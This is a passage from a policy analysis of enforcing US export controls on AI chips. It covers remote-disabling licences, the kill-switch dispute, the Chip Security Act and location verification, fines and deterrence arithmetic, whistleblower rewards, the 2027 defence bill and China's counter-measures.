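Many of the components already exist. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that some chip companies sell "operating licenses" that let them switch off certain features remotely. Intel On Demand, for example, made customers buy licences to unlock functions of processors they already owned. Nvidia's H100 has verified firmware and protection against reinstalling old versions, both of which Petrie's design needs, though it isn't clear how much of the chip's secure memory is free.

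The nearest thing to a performance limit on Nvidia's own chips was a commercial measure in 2021, when the company roughly halved the speed at which one of its gaming chips could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver without the limit. Petrie thinks offline licensing would be simpler to build, because the chip would not have to recognise what work it was doing. But a similar mistake in an official firmware release could defeat the control on any chip that could still install that version.

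CNAS wrote in December 2024 that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised user from running an exported AI chip, and that still seems to be true. Petrie had estimated that firmware could prevent this within a year and that more secure hardware would take two to four years. Those were estimates of engineering time, and manufacturers had little reason to start while neither BIS nor Congress required it.

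The main technical doubt is security. Most computer security protects an owner from outsiders, but here the attacker may be the owner, who has the chip. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only version, but argues that they might be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. That may be enough protection against a broker, but it is less reassuring against a large company backed by a government laboratory.

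The system would also do almost nothing about chips that smugglers have already delivered. Petrie suggests making the new firmware a condition of existing owners' warranties or of favourable treatment when they buy more chips. The holder of a smuggled H100 has no warranty and can't buy lawfully, so it would keep the old firmware.

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics call any feature that lets someone disable a chip remotely a kill switch. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not" have kill switches. The company points out that its processors are in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It argues that attackers could exploit a permanent control built into the hardware, and prefers software that the owner controls. Nvidia was responding partly to a US lawmaker's proposal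 to stop unauthorised AI chips from starting up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

Nvidia compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the chip a year later, and the project failed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes the same comparison and warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure had no backup.

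The comparison only partly applies to offline licensing. A chip licence doesn't let anybody read the owner's data, and since the chip needs no connection to the regulator, an attacker would have no stop command to send. Thieves who stole the regulator's key could use it to issue licences to smugglers, but not to turn off honest customers' chips. But Nvidia is right that everyone would depend on one system. An attack that closed the licensing office for a month would stop honest data centres as their allowances ran out. Data centres could keep spare licences for this, but a company that diverted its chips could use its spares to run them for another month.

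The Chip Security Act, which is mainly about verifying where exported chips are, has become the focus of this argument. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under one clause, nothing in the section directs the commerce secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

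This clause means only that the Act doesn't order the secretary to require kill switches. Supporters have overstated it, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. Nothing in the clause stops Nvidia from adding one, and the amendment leaves the secretary's other enforcement powers under ECRA unchanged. BIS could therefore still try to make a disabling feature a condition of an export licence. The amendment also directs the Commerce Department to study further ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and lets it require improved security mechanisms later.

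Opponents have exaggerated too. The Senate bill would have the government study methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy concludes that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. A study does not require manufacturers to install anything, though it is reasonable to worry about what might follow. The defence bill released on 8 December includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Huizenga's clause will matter only if it is in the text that Congress finally passes, and it would need different wording to clearly ban remote disabling.

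Foreign buyers are likely to be suspicious whatever the text says. In 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor (a hidden means of access) in Nvidia's H20 chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Nvidia denied there was one. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation is weak evidence of a backdoor, but it shows how a government could use a real kill switch to argue against buying American chips.

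Buyers in friendly countries, such as data-centre operators in Germany or the Gulf, also have reason to worry that the United States could stop their chips during a dispute over tariffs. In 2025 it cut off Chinese customers' design software during a dispute over rare earths. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence could be refused would reduce that risk, but those governments could then keep a diverted chip running against American wishes.

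The best argument for disabling diverted chips is that, apart from physical seizure, it is the only sanction that acts on the chip itself. A fine punishes the seller and a denial order restricts a named company, but neither stops 500 H100s in Shenzhen from running. If buyers expected smuggled chips to stop working within weeks, they would pay much less for them, and brokers would have less reason to take the risk. Lawful buyers might also benefit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that being able to locate and deactivate diverted chips could spare third countries from wider export controls. A Malaysian data centre that now needs an export licence for every advanced chip might accept a renewable chip licence in return for a faster decision on its exports.

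### A hospital that rents diverted chips

Innocent users are the hardest problem for this sanction. Suppose a hospital in Penang rents 16 H100s to help its radiologists read CT scans. The chips belong to a local cloud company that bought 2,000 of them from a broker who had no right to resell them. The hospital doesn't know this, so it hasn't broken General Prohibition Ten. This case is closer to the real risk than Nvidia's example of medical scanners, because Huizenga's amendment does not call for security mechanisms on chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. That would probably exempt the chips in most medical machines, but it would not exempt the rented H100s.

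If Nvidia refuses repairs, the hospital may occasionally lose one of its 16 chips and have to wait for a replacement. If Nvidia also managed to block updates, the scans would continue, but patients' records would be on machines with known security holes, so patients would bear part of the penalty for a broker's resale.

If the regulator stops renewing the chip licences, all 2,000 chips could halt in less than a week. The cloud company would know why but might not tell its customers. Radiologists can read scans without AI, so many patients would face only a delay. But the shutdown could be dangerous if the hospital relied on the system to pick out urgent cases overnight and had no backup.

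The regulator could reduce the danger by issuing one last licence for 30 days, about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, on condition that the company tells its customers immediately. The licence should cover only the chips the hospital needs, because otherwise any smuggler could keep thousands of chips running by renting a few to a clinic. The meter counts clock cycles, not scans, so the company could still put other work on the 16 exempted chips, but 16 H100s for a month are of little use for training a large AI model. The regulator could also slow the chips instead of stopping them. At half speed each scan might take twice as long to process, which the hospital could probably tolerate for a few weeks.

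A hospital in Shanghai would be harder to protect. It too might not know that it was using smuggled chips, if they came bundled into a larger contract like those of the Chinese universities. C4ADS found, however, that most of those buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. To get a final licence for the hospital, its cloud provider would have to give BIS the chips' identity numbers, which could lead investigators to the broker, and many providers would rather let the service fail. A regulator could offer the 30 days to any hospital that applied directly, but the hospital would first have to find out why its chips had stopped working.

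## Whether the penalties deter

Switching off a diverted chip limits the damage after the fact. Governments rely on the other sanctions mainly to discourage people from diverting chips in the first place. In a simple model that the economist Gary Becker made famous in 1968, a smuggler weighs the profit from a deal against the penalty and the chance of having to pay it. A penalty deters if:

**chance of punishment × loss > gain**

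### A $120 million order

Suppose a distributor can make a 20 percent profit, or $24 million, by selling $120 million of servers to a shell company that will send them to Shenzhen. The maximum fine is now twice the value of the order, or $240 million, so the expected fine exceeds the profit if the chance of paying the maximum is above 10 percent. Under H.R. 5853, which would double the maximum, the break-even chance would be 5 percent.

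BIS often settles for less than the maximum, and the break-even chance rises quickly as the fine falls:

| Fine on the $120 million order | Amount | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the value (proposed maximum) | $480 million | 5% |
| Twice the value, as Applied Materials paid | $240 million | 10% |
| The value of the goods (highest base penalty for an ordinary violation that the company did not disclose) | $120 million | 20% |
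| 27 percent of the value, as Seagate agreed to pay | $32.4 million | 74% |
| 3 percent of the value, as GlobalFoundries paid | $3.6 million | None: the fine is below the profit |

Seizing the goods can also deter. The distributor paid $96 million for the servers and loses that money if agents seize them before the buyer pays. If agents seized one such order in five, the distributor would only break even, even without a fine. If the buyer pays in advance, the buyer bears the loss instead.

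The model leaves out prison sentences, which are hard to express in dollars but probably worry a broker in Texas more than a fine on their company.

### Shell companies, slow cases and eager buyers

A shell company with $2 million in the bank can pay only $2 million of a $240 million fine. That can't outweigh a $24 million profit even if punishment is certain, and doubling the legal maximum makes no difference. Prosecutors can still threaten the owner with prison, but only if some country will arrest the owner and hand them over. Large fines work better on the established distributor that supplied the shell, because it can pay them. Since November 2026, BIS has been able to fine a distributor for an unlicensed sale to Malaysia even if the shell fooled it, which shifts more of the risk to the distributor.

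Sellers also profit long before they are penalized. Applied Materials finished its shipments to SMIC in 2022 and settled in February 2026. Cadence settled in 2025, four years after its last sales to the Chinese military university and ten years after its first. Seagate settled sooner, 19 months after its sales ended. Criminal cases against smugglers can move faster. BIS agents stopped Hsu's shipment in February 2025, and he pleaded guilty that October. But Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, is not due in court until May 2027, in a case over servers sold in 2024 and 2025.

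A business that expects a 20 percent annual return would value a $240 million fine due in five years at about $96 million today. That raises the break-even chance of being fined from 10 to 25 percent. At that rate of return, bringing the penalty forward by four years would deter slightly more than doubling it would.

Buyers complicate the calculation because many will pay more than the normal price. A distributor that faces a higher expected fine can raise its price to cover it:

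**break-even price = cost ÷ (1 − chance of punishment × fine as a multiple of the price)**

With costs of $96 million, a 10 percent chance of punishment and a fine of twice the price, the distributor must charge $120 million to break even. A fine of four times the price raises that to $160 million, but a buyer willing to pay it still gets its servers. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that racks of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. An AI developer afraid of falling behind competitors might pay much more than that, and a military laboratory may hardly care about the price.

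Under this formula, if the fine is four times the price, no price is high enough to make the sale worthwhile once the chance of punishment reaches 25 percent. With the present maximum fine, the chance would have to reach 50 percent. Both figures assume the seller can pay the fine.

In the basic model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the fine. For chip smuggling, raising the chance is probably more useful, because it also leads to more seizures and arrests, which hurt even smugglers whose companies can't pay a fine. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on ordinary crime in 2013 and found much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence.

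### The chance of getting caught

The five American prosecutions give a very rough idea of the present odds of being charged. They cover about $1 billion of servers if the Super Micro case counts only for the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks, or about $3 billion if it counts for everything the buyer purchased. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is worth $12 billion to $16 billion at the server prices in its list. Prosecutors have therefore brought charges over roughly 6 to 26 percent of the trade by value.

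That range includes the 10 percent break-even point, but it probably overstates the chance of punishment, because it counts charges and some of the main defendants are awaiting trial or out of the authorities' reach. Epoch AI also based part of its total on the same cases, so the range isn't an independent measurement. One very large case accounts for much of the value, so a smuggler who sends a few servers at a time may face quite different odds.

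BIS has few people to detect chip diversion. It had roughly 500 to 600 employees in 2025, who also handle licences and controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In recent years it has carried out about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, across all goods and countries. If a tenth of those concerned AI chips, that would be at most about 150 checks a year. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that BIS can't keep up without technological help. It cites a Financial Times report that smugglers sent more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. BIS's budget for all of 2025 was less than a fifth of that.

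Avellar and Grunewald blame outdated technology as well as a shortage of money. They also point out that BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. Most foreign data centres have no duty to keep an inventory for BIS, so an inspector in Johor may not know how many chips should be in the building. Data centres with trusted-buyer status must keep an inventory and report twice a year.

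With a reliable list, an inspector wouldn't need to check every chip. If the inspector picks serial numbers at random:

**chance of noticing a diversion = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ**, where *n* is the number of chips checked

A short visit is much more likely to detect a large diversion than a small one. If 500 of a company's 2,000 chips have gone to Shenzhen, checking ten gives a 94 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If a manager has sold 80 chips out of 10,000, ten checks have only an 8 percent chance of revealing it, and raising that chance to 91 percent takes about 300 checks.

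Inspectors also have to be sure that the chips are real. After the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that machines run and that nobody has moved the labels. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips, since a company can't return chips it has already sold. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but a company could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. The researchers propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of this work, but BIS has no accreditation system yet.

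### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Location verification could show where thousands of chips are without anybody visiting them. The most promising method measures how quickly a chip replies. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only the chip's own secret key can answer, and times the response. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so:

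**greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 150 km**

If a chip registered in Johor answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. To fake a location in Johor, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and leave a device there that can use it.

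A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a data centre that follows the rules may have a congested network. A chip in a box sends no reply, so this system might not have shown whether Megaspeed's missing chips were in a Malaysian warehouse or a Chinese one. Avellar and Grunewald would treat a missing or strange reply as a reason to send an inspector, not as proof of smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some form of verification. The July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) specified location verification. It also required licence holders to report promptly to BIS if they got "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

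The version Huizenga offered in June 2026 leaves more to the Commerce Department. Commerce would have 210 days to study the options, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. It could choose timed replies, on-site audits, or regular statements from an American company that controls the chips and can account for all of them. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require changes to a chip's hardware.

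The June text also changed the duty to report. Under it, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Commerce would not have to impose this duty, but it could be broader than the one in the 2025 draft. Suppose 500 chips in Penang stop responding. Under the 2025 draft, the exporter could argue that the lack of a response was not "credible information". Under the June text, Commerce could require a report unless the company found the chips or repaired the system within a reasonable time.

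The June amendment would also let BIS keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and demand the information for it from designers, distributors, exporters and others. The register would give inspectors a list they now lack. Breaking any of these rules would violate ECRA and carry the usual fines and prison terms, so an established company would have a strong reason to look for missing chips and report them.

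Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other things, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and figures to support the decision.

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative and cosponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's own staff told him tracking was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked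 it to confirm his account.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself, but Nvidia's later actions support it. About two and a half weeks after the interview, the company announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for specialist cloud customers abroad. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the software can track processors for US government audits. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is evidently possible. The industry's doubts are more reasonable when the customer is trying to cheat, because the software would have to withstand tampering by someone who owns the machine and has months to work on it. But a system that catches only careless smugglers could still raise the odds of being caught considerably, and if it lost contact with chips in Penang, BIS would at least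 know where to look.

Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Nvidia opposes this kind of permission system.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, criticises the bill as too weak in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and that an owner who knows the date can prepare for the visit. This is a fair point after the Super Micro case, but "periodic" doesn't have to mean predictable, and Commerce could write surprise visits into its rule. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. They are upper limits, but an agency short of staff will probably use most of the time it has.

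### Rewards for informants

Other smuggling leaves evidence that no chip can report, such as a message naming the real buyer. Employees see this evidence, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them to report it to BIS. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). An informant whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. BIS would have to open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also provide confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

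Suppose a clerk at the distributor reports the $120 million order, and BIS collects the maximum fine of $240 million. The clerk would receive between $24 million and $72 million. Even the lowest reward equals the distributor's entire profit on the deal, so the distributor couldn't easily pay the clerk to stay quiet. It would also have to worry that someone else who handled the order might report it.

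But the reward depends on money collected. If the clerk worked for the shell company, and BIS could recover only $2 million, the reward would be at most $600,000. An informant would have received nothing from Coastal's $1.7 million fine unless BIS later ended the suspension and collected the money. And if a tip led to prison sentences but no fine, the informant might receive nothing. The programme would therefore work best at large companies such as server makers and distributors, where employees know the most about orders and the employer can pay a fine. Large fines are also most likely to deter these companies.

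The design follows the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial fraud, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2011. Fines would fund the rewards and running costs, and anything left over would go to the Treasury. Congress wouldn't have to appropriate money, but BIS would get no extra investigators. If the rewards attract thousands of tips, its existing staff will have to sort them, and the 60-day limit could pull agents away from current cases.

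ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement* names Republican Tom Kean and Democrat Julie Johnson as the sponsors of the House version. The chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China support it. After the Senate vote, the bill still needed the House's approval and the president's signature.

### The 2027 defence bill

The Chip Security Act has a faster route because negotiators put it into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), and the leaders of the two armed services committees released a negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also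 contains a water-projects bill and a forestry bill. Members will vote for a package like this even if they dislike parts of it.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) lists three export-control measures: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Nvidia, with White House support, had helped remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill. This time the Megaspeed scandal had weakened Nvidia's position.

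Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a Korean news report, gives the fullest account of the terms:

- Commerce must refuse every licence to export AI chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. It can't change that level for 18 months, which rules out chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class.
- The existing cap on shipments of weaker controlled chips to China and Macau, half of what American customers receive, becomes law. Commerce must also show Congress each application and proposed licence for these chips at least 15 days before approving it.
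- Companies from countries of concern need permission to use advanced chips abroad over the internet, above a certain scale.
- AI chips exported for data centres must have a security mechanism that can verify whether someone has diverted them.
- Commerce must issue rules within 150 days on chipmaking equipment, and extend US controls to the equipment of allies that don't adopt similar ones.

These terms widen the range of punishable acts more than they raise the punishment. The rule on remote use, for example, would give BIS a firmer legal basis for penalising a data centre that rents too many chips to a Chinese developer. Neither Busan Ilbo nor Shepardson and Freifeld mention higher maximum fines or whistleblower rewards in the bill, although they could have missed a short clause in more than 4,000 pages.

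The bill could also make smuggling more profitable. If Chinese developers can't buy Blackwell chips lawfully for at least 18 months, some will offer smugglers more for them. Faisal reports that Nvidia has also stopped selling H200s, the strongest lawful alternative, under the existing licences. If buyers paid $144 million for the servers in the $120 million order, the distributor's profit would double to $48 million. The maximum fine would rise only to $288 million, so the break-even chance of being fined would go from 10 to about 17 percent. If the final text keeps the June deadlines, Commerce could take a year to put the security mechanisms in place, and the incentive to smuggle would rise before then.

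As of 9 December 2026 the bill was not law. The House could vote on it that week, and it would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

### China's orders not to comply

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three measures in July. China has also told companies to ignore some US sanctions, and it has several laws it could use against people who help enforce export controls.

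Under rules from January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry can forbid companies to comply with a foreign law that improperly stops Chinese companies from trading with a third country. A Chinese company that loses business because somebody complied anyway can sue for damages in a Chinese court. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, covers a broader range of foreign measures that China considers discriminatory. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, the ministry said that anyone who carried out or assisted with the American measures might be breaking that law. Another law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval.

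Suppose a Singaporean distributor suspects that a customer has passed servers to a Chinese laboratory, and its staff in Shanghai have the invoices. If they send them to BIS, they may break Chinese law, but if they don't, the company loses the credit that BIS gives for cooperation and may face a larger fine. Some companies in that position will decide not to investigate closely.

The effect on smuggling cases is probably modest, because the United States already gets little help from inside China. It can't extradite Shao, and most of its evidence comes from American suppliers, shipping companies and intercepted cargo. The damage could be greater in countries such as Malaysia, whose data centres often have Chinese customers. A Malaysian operator might hesitate to hand over a customer list if China could retaliate against its business there. Chinese orders would also undermine the licences for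 H200s, which depend on Chinese buyers providing accurate information about their own customers, and BIS could respond by refusing the licences.

Pressure has sometimes worked on China. Before October 2022, its government often delayed or prevented end-use checks. BIS then announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company concerned would go on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. After another 60 days, it would go on the Entity List. China began to allow more checks, and that December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after successful inspections. The companies had a reason to ask their government to cooperate, and a way off the list if it did. That might not work for a laboratory full of smuggled chips, since the people running it would not want an inspection.

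### Small penalties first, or large ones

The 60-day policy is an example of graduated sanctions, which start with a modest penalty and get heavier if the problem continues. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that communities which successfully shared fisheries and irrigation systems often punished people this way. A first offence might earn a small fine, and repeated offences could lead to expulsion. BIS has most of the steps it would need, from warning letters through fines and suspended denial orders to a full denial order, but it doesn't have to use them in sequence.

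Graduated penalties give an offender a reason to stop. If selling 80 chips to a broker brings the same ban as selling 2,000, a manager who has already sold 80 has little to lose by continuing. Graduated penalties also limit the harm when BIS makes a mistake. BIS can pause a company's shipments on fairly weak evidence and lift the pause if it was wrong, but a company that loses all its suppliers for a year may go out of business before the mistake is corrected.

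Small penalties are enough to deter small diversions by companies with a lawful business to protect. For example, a cloud company in Johor might lose $10 million if it couldn't buy new chips for a year. At $50,000 a chip and a 20 percent profit margin, diverting 80 chips would earn it $800,000, so a one-year ban would deter it if the chance of receiving the ban were above 8 percent. Diverting 2,000 chips would bring in $100 million and earn it $20 million, more than it would lose even if the ban were certain. To deter a diversion that large, BIS would need to add a fine. With the legal maximum of $200 million, the fine and ban together would deter the company if the chance of receiving them were above about 9.5 percent.

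The members of Ostrom's communities knew each other and expected to stay, whereas a shell company may place one order and disappear. If BIS only warned first offenders, every new shell could divert one shipment without penalty, and the government can't easily recover the chips afterwards. Sophgo's dealings with TSMC show how much one customer can obtain before anyone notices. The argument for a severe first penalty is strong in these cases.

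The scale would therefore be better based on the size of the diversion, what the company knew and whether it came forward, with less weight on whether this was its first offence. A late inventory report could bring a warning. If a company can't account for chips, every supplier could immediately pause new shipments to it until it produces them. A company that knowingly sends servers to a smuggler could receive a denial order on its first offence, extended to its owner's other companies. A company that reports its own manager for selling 80 chips would keep its supplies if it dismissed the manager and fixed its controls.

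Quickly pausing sales to Megaspeed in the summer of 2025 might have made a real difference, because the company reportedly kept importing Nvidia's chips after Nvidia had cut it off. A temporary order would have bound every seller while investigators looked into the company. To issue one, BIS would have needed evidence that a violation was under way or about to happen, or a new power to act on less evidence.

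Moderate penalties can also be easier to carry out. BIS can pause a large company's shipments for a month with limited harm to its customers, whereas closing the company would hurt thousands of people who did nothing wrong. ZTE's denial order was severe enough to stop the company's business, and the president had it lifted after three months. A large Chinese company might reasonably expect a similar order to be lifted too, but a one-month pause could be over before anyone had time to negotiate an end to it.
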